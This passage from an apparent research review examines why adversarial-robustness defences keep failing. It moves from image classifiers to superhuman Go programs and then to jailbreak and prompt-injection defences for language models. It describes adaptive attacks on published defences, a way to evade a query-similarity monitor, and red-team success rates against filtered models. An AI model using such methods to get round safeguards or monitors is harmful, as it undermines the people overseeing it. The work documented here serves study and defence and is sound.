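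The largest early drop in accuracy came from removing CrossMax during the attack. The pictures altered this way also fooled the model with CrossMax restored, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient from the attack. The figures come from only 100 test pictures, but an error of a few points would not be enough to make the claim hold.

The first version of the re-test also had a fault, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the previous stage's result instead of the original picture, so its changes could be ten times too large. The corrected attack stayed within the budget and still broke the defence, but the error shows that attacks need independent checking too.

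### Sabre and AI-Guardian

IEEE S&P, one of the most prestigious computer-security conferences, accepted broken defences two years in a row, even though its reviewers think about attackers professionally. The first was AI-Guardian. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, found it no more robust than an undefended model. GPT-4 wrote all the code for the attack, following Carlini's instructions.

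Sabre is a defence that cleans each picture before a network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the result to a bug in the test code. The code applied the remedy for shattered gradients to a step that already had a useful gradient, which replaced that gradient with a worse one. After Carlini fixed the bug by changing one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

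The designers revised their code three times, and on CIFAR-10 each version's accuracy under attack fell to 4% or less after another small change. In one version, a rounding function had a gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. To break the last version, Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps.

Reviewers could have caught the problem without running any code. The paper reported about 93% accuracy under an attack budget large enough to turn any picture grey, which is impossible. On a set of speech recordings, the defence's accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to as much as 95.7% under attack. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a published testing checklist and images from the paper. The paper also reported that adversarial training kept only about 30% accuracy on handwritten digits, when the correct figure was about 90%. The difficulty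 of adversarial robustness doesn't excuse a review that missed these errors, but two papers are too few to show how common such reviews are.

### How few defences anyone re-tests

The literature is too large for a handful of people to check. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples held 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation of the list had added 2,806 by September 2026. A classifier selects these papers, and only some concern defences for image classifiers, since they also cover related topics such as jailbreaks of language models.

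For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. By their count, later work had shown just over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, about 2% of that total. The percentage is rough, because the 1,652 include some papers that propose no defence and many close variants of adversarial training, which don't each need a separate attack. Still, most proposed defences have probably never been tested independently.

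Re-testing is also slow and brings little credit. The team picked 211 varied defences with public code and, after a few hours' work on each, could get only 46 to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The team adds that researchers don't usually count breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attack papers break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. The field has relied heavily on a few people for this work. Carlini is an author of every re-evaluation described above, though others do it too (Croce and colleagues broke nine defences in 2022).

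Automated testing has only partly helped. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a reasonably strong test that needs no tuning. Its creators described it as a complement to adaptive attacks, but authors have used it as a substitute. On CIFAR-100, the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere failed on 52% of images under AutoAttack and on more than 85% under an attack adapted to it.

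AI agents could in principle adapt an attack to each defence. The *AutoAdvExBench* tests of early 2025 gave agents a defence's paper and code and asked them to produce images that fooled the defence. The best agent on real research code succeeded 21% of the time. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time on simplified teaching versions of known defences but only 13% of the time on real code. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

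Opinions differ on whether stricter testing has changed what gets published. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the 2020 guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention, but gives no data. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many evaluations still lack rigour.

### What authors and reviewers gain

In the 2020 essay, Carlini complained that careful authors are at a disadvantage because negative results are hard to publish and reviewers reject modest claims. The papers that get published make sweeping claims and use tests too weak to refute them. Carlini would rather see researchers "do something incremental, well".

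Reviewers can undervalue testing. Carlini (2022) recalls in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* that a conference rejected the original paper, which introduced a simple and strong attack, as having "no real insights". By Carlini's account, it later became the sixth most cited paper ever published at a computer-security conference. This is one author's account of an attack paper, so it doesn't show how reviewers treat defences with modest claims. ICLR publishes its reviews, so someone could check whether such defences receive lower scores.

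Incentives can't be the whole explanation either. Researchers in ordinary image classification feel the same pressure to publish, yet their accuracy figures are mostly sound. Unlike clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be inflated by a lack of effort in testing, because a weak attack finds fewer errors. In their 2019 testing guide, Carlini and colleagues also named the difficulty of evaluation as a large cause of the failures. That difficulty is partly intrinsic, since nobody can usually compute the true worst case, and it makes ordinary academic incentives more damaging than they would be elsewhere.

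### The comparison with cryptography

The cipher Carlini used as a contrast in the 2022 talk is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The US standards agency NIST opened a public competition for it in 1997 and adopted the winner in 2001, which is still in use. No one has proved that AES is secure, and people trust it because skilled attackers have tried and failed to break it. Robustness researchers mostly depend on the same kind of evidence, so the comparison is fair in that important respect.

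But cipher designers have a much easier task in three respects:

- **They choose the function.** A cipher can be any scrambling that the key reverses, and if it looks weak, its designer can repeat the scrambling more times. A classifier has to match the labels that people give to photographs, and no one can write that function down. It has to come from examples.
- **They want small changes to have large effects.** Changing one bit of a message should change the encrypted version unpredictably, which hides any pattern from an attacker. A robust classifier needs the opposite, since its answer must stay the same under every small change and still depend on what the picture shows.
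- **They keep a secret.** An attacker may know everything about a cipher except its key. In the standard robustness problem, the attacker knows every parameter of the model.

Starting the comparison at the AES competition also favours cryptography, because the competition came after decades of public research on ciphers, while the modern study of adversarial examples in deep networks began in 2013. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini asks whether the field is like cryptography in the 1990s and answers "Maybe not". One reason, which Carlini credits to David Evans, is the standard of success. Cryptographers expect an attack to succeed with a probability of about 2<sup>−128</sup> and call a cipher broken at 2<sup>−127</sup>. In machine learning, a good defence stops about half of attacks, and people call it broken when it stops none.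 Carlini concludes that the field resembles cryptography before Claude Shannon gave the subject its mathematical foundations in the 1940s, a comparison that makes ten years without a solution unremarkable.

The comparison with the AES competition is useful as a criticism of how the field checks its ideas, but it doesn't prove that a robust classifier should exist by now. AES entrants had good reason to attack one another's designs, because only one could win. Someone who breaks a single rival defence against adversarial examples gets little reward, and the difficulty of the problem doesn't explain why the field set up its rewards that way.

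### How a hard problem fills journals with broken defences

An invented example shows how many of these failed defences the problem's hardness could produce without any change in researchers' habits. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas for a defence. Every defence that works passes its tests, as do 20% of those that don't, and journals publish whatever passes.

| | 1 in 100 ideas works | 30 in 100 ideas work |
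|---|---|---|
| Working defences, all published | 10 | 300 |
| Broken defences | 990 | 700 |
| Broken defences that pass and get published | 198 | 140 |
| Share of published defences that are sound | 10 of 208, or 5% | 300 of 440, or 68% |

The researchers are equally careful in both columns. The main difference is that few ideas work in the first, so anyone who re-tests that literature properly will find nearly everything broken and may wrongly conclude that the field is careless.

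In the case shown in the first column, better testing would make the literature more reliable but would not improve the defences themselves. If only 2% of broken defences passed testing, about a third of the published defences would be sound, but there would still be only ten sound ones. Robust accuracy would rise faster only if researchers used the time they saved to find better ideas.

The same arithmetic suggests that working ideas are rare. Suppose 30% of ideas worked and journals did no filtering, so that 30% of published defences were sound. The chance that thirteen defences picked at random would all be broken is 0.7<sup>13</sup>, or about 1%. Tramèr and colleagues didn't pick at random, but they would have been unlikely to find thirteen failures if working ideas were common.

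Defences that work may be rare because the problem is hard, or because researchers keep trying the wrong ideas. Zhang and colleagues note that the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere mostly combined approaches that had failed before, including random changes to the input image and voting among several layers. But they don't think researchers should avoid old ideas, because adversarial training revived one that others had wrongly dismissed.

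The example also treats the 20% as fixed, but it depends on what researchers do. It could have been much lower for defences from 2020 onwards, because the tools that broke them already existed.

### Whether gains survived better testing

Stricter testing has not clearly sped up confirmed progress so far, as it should have if weak testing had been the main obstacle to robustness. After AutoAttack became the common test in 2020, the best score on CIFAR-10 rose by about eight points in four years, mostly through more and better training images and more computation. Those gains survived re-testing, but they came from strengthening adversarial training, which had already survived the 2018 re-tests. No new kind of defence has overtaken it on that benchmark. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but lists familiar faults: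 it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, and doesn't protect against kinds of alteration it wasn't trained on.

Researchers also learned from the early failures. In *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues for measuring progress by what researchers learn, and lists a lesson for each round of broken defences: gradient masking in 2016, the choice of what an attack should maximise and the transfer of attacks between models in 2017, and obfuscated gradients in 2018. For 2019, the list has only question marks. By this measure, the clearest waste of effort began after 2018, when defences kept failing for reasons that had already been published.

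A better test of the two explanations would be to take a random sample of defences from each year and attack them all with the same care. If the share that fails has dropped sharply since 2018 while the best robust accuracy has risen slowly, bad testing was a problem but not the main obstacle. If the share has stayed high, weak testing may still make it hard to tell which ideas work. Such a study has been impractical because attacking hundreds of defences by hand takes so much work, but capable AI agents could make it feasible.

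## The choice of small pixel changes as the standard problem

Better tests would show which defences resist small pixel changes, but not whether resisting them protects any system that people use. Since 2018 several researchers have complained that the standard problem resembles few real attacks. If they are right, even careful work on it would also be misdirected effort, because it would bring little practical benefit.

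### How the budget became the standard

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the discovery that tiny changes fool deep networks had no security purpose at first. A year after the discovery, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned it into a way to measure robustness. Goodfellow explains the reason in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). To test a classifier on pictures outside its data set, researchers need to know the right answers, and paying people to label every attacked picture is slow and expensive. But a picture very close to a labelled photograph of a frog almost certainly shows a frog too, so researchers can reuse the label for any picture within a set distance of the photograph, called the budget.

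By this reasoning, the budget for pixel changes should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes invisible.

The same reasoning led to a limit on each colour value instead of on total distance. In Goodfellow's comparison of handwritten digits, the closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8, but it was still plainly a 4. A Euclidean limit that allowed the noise would also allow some 4s to become 9s. Measured by the largest change to any one pixel, the noise is 0.3 and the closest digits from different classes are 0.76 apart. A limit between those two values allows the noise and keeps the classes separate.

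Goodfellow calls defending against small pixel changes a "toy game" and the field's drosophila, the fruit fly that biologists study because it is convenient. Researchers hoped that some simple method would solve this problem and also work on images that could not be labeled automatically. Instead, the best methods trained models directly on attacks within the allowed limit on pixel changes, and the models were not robust to attacks outside that limit.

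### Where pixel distance and human judgement disagree

Moving a photograph one pixel to the left barely changes how it looks. But at the edge between a white boat and dark water, some colour values may change by 200 levels, while the usual budget allows eight. Gilmer and colleagues note that such a shift is large for most pictures by any of the usual distance measures. A small rotation has the same effect. The budget can also be too generous for tiny pictures. After an attack within it, about 7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures no longer fitted their labels.

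Gilmer and colleagues tested how far robustness within the budget extends beyond it. They used Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit model, which nobody had yet broken within its budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and let those pixels take any value. The digits stayed easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. Half the time, it succeeded within six tries.

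This didn't break the defence in the sense used in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 testing guide, because the designers had promised protection only within the budget. But it does show that a model can do well on the standard problem and still fail against an attacker who uses a pen.

### Which attackers face such a limit

Gilmer and colleagues worked out the standard rules from well over fifty papers on defences. The rules limit the size of the change and require the attacker to start from a randomly chosen picture. They then looked for real situations that match these rules, and sorted attackers by what they are free to do.

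| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A person banned from a building, disguised to pass both cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam email, or malware that must still work |
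| Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A video pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate the changes. A spammer doesn't start from a random email. In many of these cases the attacker would benefit from a less noticeable attack, but none of them requires an unnoticeable one.

The examples that defence papers gave as motivation didn't justify the problem either. The most common was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works on every model. Self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs. Another example was a number plate altered to fool traffic cameras, but a misread plate would only go to a human reviewer. A spray that overexposes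 the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. A cheque altered to fool a bank's cheque-reading machine would fail as soon as a teller compared it with the transaction.

An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. On average, an attacker would need about 8 random pictures to find an error in Mądry and colleagues' defended 2017 CIFAR-10 network, and about 21 for the same design after ordinary training.

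Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. He thought designers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose the model that makes the fewest mistakes overall. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean pictures and close to zero under attack, while a leading robust model scores 93.6% and 73.1%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 7.5% of the pictures.

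### What security papers tested and what attackers did

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly from imagined scenarios. Four years later, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined evidence from companies and all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021.

| Feature of the 88 papers | Share |
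|---|---|
| Focused on attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
| Ran their evaluations on images | 63% |
| Considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experimented on real systems | 20% |
| Never mentioned costs | 27% |

The survey shows a general preference for convenient test subjects, even at security conferences. It also covers threats such as poisoned training data and doesn't count how many papers used a pixel budget.

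Their best evidence about real attackers comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector relies on image classifiers, so it is the kind of system that adversarial examples should threaten. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of them, until they had 100 that could be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it or other parts on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. None of these changes requires computing a gradient, though the researchers admit they can't prove how anyone made a page.

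The sample favours the study's conclusion because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack could make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would keep that page out of the sample. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it could have missed the most sophisticated attacks.

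Another case study describes how Facebook fights spam. Before a classifier evaluates a post's content, other checks look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. An attack that needs thousands of tries against the content classifier is likely to fail at the first check.

The remaining case is a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, made only 320 queries but took until the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. The third-place competitor, working alone, used 608 queries and finished by day 12. Research papers often measure an attack's effort in queries, and by that measure alone the winners' attack would look the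 easiest. The winners had planned to copy the detectors, but that would have taken too many queries, so they relied on detailed knowledge of web pages instead.

*Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini's slides for a 2021 talk, gives a checklist for attack research: new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Carlini suggests content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets. With malware, for instance, the attacker can make almost no queries and doesn't know which features the detector uses, and limits on the size of a change don't matter. Carlini also wants researchers to defend such systems, mainly because doing so would expose the limits of their current tools.

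### Powers granted to attackers and denied to defenders

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard rules have also held back defence research. The attacker usually gets full knowledge of the model and unlimited tries, while the defender has to secure the model without the monitoring, account limits and alarms that protect most computer systems. All 31 defences against altered inputs in a widely used IBM software library either change the model or filter its inputs.

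They examine one attack in detail, from a 2023 paper about software that detects improper access to patient records. The attack assumes that the attacker is a hospital employee who somehow has full access to the detection model. Even when the attacker knows only part of the hospital's records, the attack relies on about 24,700 access requests from a single week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. An employee with that much access could probably bypass the detector anyway.

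To show what defenders could do with more freedom, Eykholt and colleagues added a monitor to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most attacks search for an error in small steps, so the monitor stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new one is nearly identical to any of them. It stopped 93 of 100 gradient attacks and 87 of 100 random-search attacks. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary pictures, it raised no false alarms.

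An attacker who knows about the monitor can send harmless pictures between the steps of an attack to push the earlier steps out of the monitor's memory. With 35 rounds of harmless pictures between steps, the monitor still stopped 75 of 100 gradient attacks, but with more rounds the attacks nearly always succeeded. The extra queries take time and may cost the attacker money, which Eykholt and colleagues count as a benefit. But the monitor is useless against someone who has a private copy of the model or trains an imitation of it from innocent-looking queries, and Eykholt and colleagues offer no remedy for this.

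That possibility is one reason for the strict rules. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues say that designers may keep something secret only if they can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out from queries. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a neural network meets neither very well, since retraining it is expensive and attackers can often imitate it. The rules are therefore reasonable for judging a model, but they are of little use for judging how hard the whole system is to attack.

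Eykholt and colleagues also count 21 papers on attacks and only 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023, and they blame the imbalance on excessive suspicion among reviewers. The count fits that explanation, but it would look the same if working defences were much harder to find than attacks.

### The case for a precise but unrealistic problem

Carlini and colleagues give other reasons for studying robustness besides protection against criminals. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while a deliberate search might find one quickly. Another is to compare machines with people, who are hardly affected by changes that ruin a classifier's accuracy. Researchers can pursue both purposes without imagining a realistic criminal, but they need a clear definition of which changes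 count.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the pixel budget against the complaints that it is too weak, because real attackers don't have to stay within it, and too strong, because it lets them set every pixel exactly. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for any model in a security-critical role. They add that nobody can formally define when two pictures have the same meaning. Researchers could train a second network to judge this, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once, and no proof that relied on the second network would be sound.

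They also argue that methods developed for pixel changes carry over to other kinds of change. To prove that a classifier resists rotation, for example, researchers can describe the rotation by its angle and limit the angle instead of the pixel changes.

Whether pixel robustness is necessary depends on what the real attacker can do. A pirate who can crop a video can also change its pixels slightly, so a copyright filter that fails against small changes will fail against a pirate who can find them. Against such an attacker, resisting small pixel changes is an easier version of the real problem. But if a spammer can't query Facebook's classifier repeatedly, the system around the classifier might still stop the spammer even if the classifier fails the standard test badly. Pixel robustness is therefore necessary for a model that has to withstand a well-informed attacker on its own, but not for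 every system that contains a model.

Even where robustness to small pixel changes is necessary, it may be far from enough, as the attacks on the background of handwritten digits showed. Rando and colleagues still prefer precise problems for scientific work because researchers can measure progress on them. They ask authors to state whether a paper is about a real security risk or about scientific understanding, so that reviewers can judge it by the right standard. Many defence papers blurred this distinction by claiming a security benefit for results on the toy problem.

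### What the choice of problem can explain

The choice of problem helps explain why thousands of papers did so little for systems in use. Few known attackers use only tiny changes, and robustness to them gives little protection against other attacks while lowering accuracy on unmodified inputs. This is fairly strong evidence that researchers who aimed to improve security misdirected their effort. The evidence is weaker for those who wanted to understand neural networks, since it mattered more to them that the problem was clear than that it was realistic.

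The same criticism can't explain why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about 74%. Researchers worked on that problem for years, with a public leaderboard and an agreed budget, and concentrating on one target should have helped them reach it. The budget can't be what makes the problem hard either, because it restricts the attacker. An attacker allowed any change that preserves the content has all the same options and many more. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, and Rando and colleagues expect little success in defending against them if the field can't solve its precisely defined problems first.

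Other parts of the standard rules do make the problem harder. Goodfellow says the main reason it remains unsolved is that the defender has to move first. The defender publishes a finished model, and the attacker then studies it for as long as necessary. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on examples of it and usually wins. Spam filtering falls between these two cases, because both sides keep adapting. Research on such repeated contests might have produced more useful defences, but it would have addressed an easier problem and left the standard one open.

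The choice of small pixel changes could also have slowed progress on the standard problem indirectly, by drawing researchers towards methods that train against the measured attack and away from ideas that would have worked more widely. In 2018, Goodfellow recommended looking for such ideas. Nobody has yet found one that beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so there isn't much evidence that this happened.

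## Go programs and language models as further tests

Go programs and language models help to separate the two explanations because neither involves a pixel budget. The goal in Go is to win, so a badly chosen problem can't be the cause of failure. Language models are commercial products, so their developers have more to gain from working defences than academic researchers do.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

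In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it. The opponents could make only legal moves. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its parameters.

In one study, the best opponent trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman strength. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

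The opponent is bad enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. Human experts learned its strategy and used it without a computer's help to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which resembles adversarial training because each side tries to exploit the other's mistakes. An idealised form of self-play provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play has no such guarantee, and it left KataGo with more than one weakness. The researchers' first opponent was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. They blocked this opponent's attack with a fixed rule, then trained the stronger opponent against the repaired program.

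### Three defences for Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to make Go programs resistant to such opponents. They expected Go to be an unusually favourable setting because the programs are already superhuman, an attacker has few legal moves, and robustness doesn't inherently conflict with ordinary skill. The known attack was also simple enough that beginners could easily learn to defend against it.

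They tested three defences:

- **Hand-written positions.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from positions based on the known attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The team trained a new opponent, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this for nine rounds.
- **A different network.** KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, caused the weakness. The team replaced it with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

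The first two defences worked well against the opponents used in training, but all three failed against new ones. The table gives the win rates of opponents trained to beat each program.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
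| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. The 42% came from another opponent, whose training took about a quarter of the computation used for the program it attacked.

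Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the original attack. People see the resemblance at once and can defend against all of them in much the same way, but the programs had to learn each variant separately. Adversarially trained image classifiers have a similar problem with new pictures.

### What Go can rule out

Several possible causes of slow progress don't apply to Go. Researchers agree on what counts as success, and anyone can check a claim by playing more games. A program can generate as much practice data as its computing budget allows. A strategy that no opponent can exploit exists in theory, though nobody can compute it. The remaining possible causes are a shortage of computation and the lack of an adequate training method.

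The experiments don't settle which of these matters more. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which has worked in other games. If that succeeded, the main obstacle would have been the lack of a suitable method.

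However, very few people have worked on the problem. That could be why, as of early December 2026, no later study appears to have produced a Go program that withstands newly trained opponents. The Go results show that the obvious defences can fail even with a clear goal and honest testing, but not that a large, well-directed effort would fail too.

### Why language models are a harder case

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden, such as help with building a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. A company can lose customers over either, so developers have reason to prevent both even if they publish nothing. If academic incentives were the main obstacle to robustness, these companies should be doing much better than academic researchers did with images.

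Rando and colleagues argue that the comparison isn't so simple, because adversarial problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Success is harder to judge for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers, which succeed if the label is wrong. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and non-experts can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. The attacker's options are also hard to limit. For images, it makes sense to limit how much the attacker can change, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. For language models, researchers usually allow any input, because the model shouldn't give a forbidden answer whatever the user typed. In some versions of the problem, the attacker may even retrain the model.

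Robustness is harder to achieve for language models than for image models, partly because text consists of separate units and can't change by tiny amounts. Gradients are therefore less useful to an attacker than they are with images. Automated searches work poorly, and human attackers did better in the evidence that Rando and colleagues cite. These properties of text also make defence harder, because adversarial training needs strong attacks to train on and certified defences need a limit on what the attacker can do. Designers therefore train mostly against attacks they already know about.

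Researchers usually evaluate a defence by having another language model judge whether the defended model's answers are harmful. If the defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score even though both miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well. Companies often update their models without announcing it, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce.

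Some of these difficulties come from how researchers state the problem. Machine unlearning, for example, originally meant removing the influence of one training example from a model, and exact solutions exist. For language models, researchers now often try to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the model's other knowledge of biology. Nobody has defined precisely what success would mean. Prompt injection is better defined, because a tester can check whether the model sent an email that its user never asked for.

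### Four opposing views

Rando and colleagues also set out four reasons for thinking they might be wrong:

- **The field has moved on to the right problem.** Researchers chose to study real attackers who face no artificial limits. The work may look harder only because they stopped simplifying it.
- **Jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images.** A classifier has to recognise guacamole in one picture and avoid seeing it in another. A language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that "never" is hard to define or test.
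- **Lowering the risk may be enough.** Companies surround their models with other safeguards, which clearly protect users. Rando and colleagues accept this but worry that secret and complicated systems prevent independent testing.
- **Newer models are harder to attack.** Rando and colleagues agree that this is probably true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

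The third view is the most important for judging the two explanations. Companies can use monitoring and account limits, which defenders cannot use in the standard image problem. If a layered system works well enough, researchers may have spent years on a harder version of the problem than most users needed solved. But a company needs to know how well its system works, and rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

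### Simpler goals and larger tests

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues blame misdirected effort more directly. They largely attribute the slow progress on images to a narrow focus on benchmark scores without rigorous evaluation, and warn that work on language models could repeat the mistake. Current tests measure both whether a model has learned the rules its developer wants and whether an attacker can make it break them. If a model copies a copyrighted text, the attack may have made it break a rule, or its developer may never have forbidden copying.

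They propose narrower tests to separate the two explanations. In one, a model must never use a slur, which a computer can check with little ambiguity. In another, developers train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input. Because a successful attack certainly exists, a search that fails to find it is too weak.

This second test would replace a check that works for images but not for text. If an image defence survives an attack with an unlimited budget, it must have been tested badly. Automated attacks on text often fail even when the model has no special defence, so a low success rate may mean only that the attack was poor. Schwinn and colleagues also expect fewer independent re-tests than for images, because large models cost more to run and adapting an attack takes a lot of human work.

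Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* how unreliable current measurements can be. Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A test of this size can't reliably separate a defence that stops 45% of attacks from one that stops 55%.

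They also ran one attack on one model with several reasonable choices of text formatting and numerical precision, and its success rate varied between 71% and 85%. Leaving out the model's standard opening instructions lowered the rate to 47%. A paper could therefore report a large improvement that came entirely from such details. Larger test sets and an agreed set-up would fix much of this problem, so it is better evidence of misdirected effort than of intrinsic hardness.

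Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple tests could draw attention away from real attacks. People experimenting with complete systems found some of the most effective jailbreaks, which automated attacks on simplified problems had missed.

### Layered filters

Defenders of a language model can use a second model to detect weapon-building instructions in its answers, however the attacker obtained them. Image classifiers lack this option because they output only a label, and the label "guacamole" gives no sign that the picture showed a cat.

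Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, in which separate filters check the user's request and the model's answer. On a fixed set of generated attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the system rose by 23.7%. In a public trial, four participants still got past all eight levels of the test. The company's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and a fortieth of the computation used by the team's own baseline filter.

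These drawbacks are small compared with the several points of clean accuracy that robust image classifiers usually lose. But the filters protect against only a few kinds of extremely dangerous content and don't have to keep every answer correct under attack. They are evidence that defenders can make progress on a narrower goal.

Tests of newer models also suggest improvement, but mainly against known attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. An attack that adapted to the model's answers succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1.

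Fable 5 looked more robust partly because it more often declined to engage. It answered 56.1% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. The study's attack success rates, adjusted for this difference, are 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Robustness also varied by subject. One update nearly halved the attack success rate on child safety, from 10.17% to 5.49%, while results in other categories got worse.

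### Re-tests of published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues independently re-tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Re-tests of image defences had produced very similar results, and the developers of the new defences could have learned from them.

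*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, adapts its attacks to each defence automatically. Its creators doubt that any defence based on recognising malicious text can succeed, because the attacker can always adapt to the latest version. The two most robust designs they tested, CaMeL and ROPE, instead restrict where the details of each action may come from, so that text in an email, for example, can't determine who receives the user's files.

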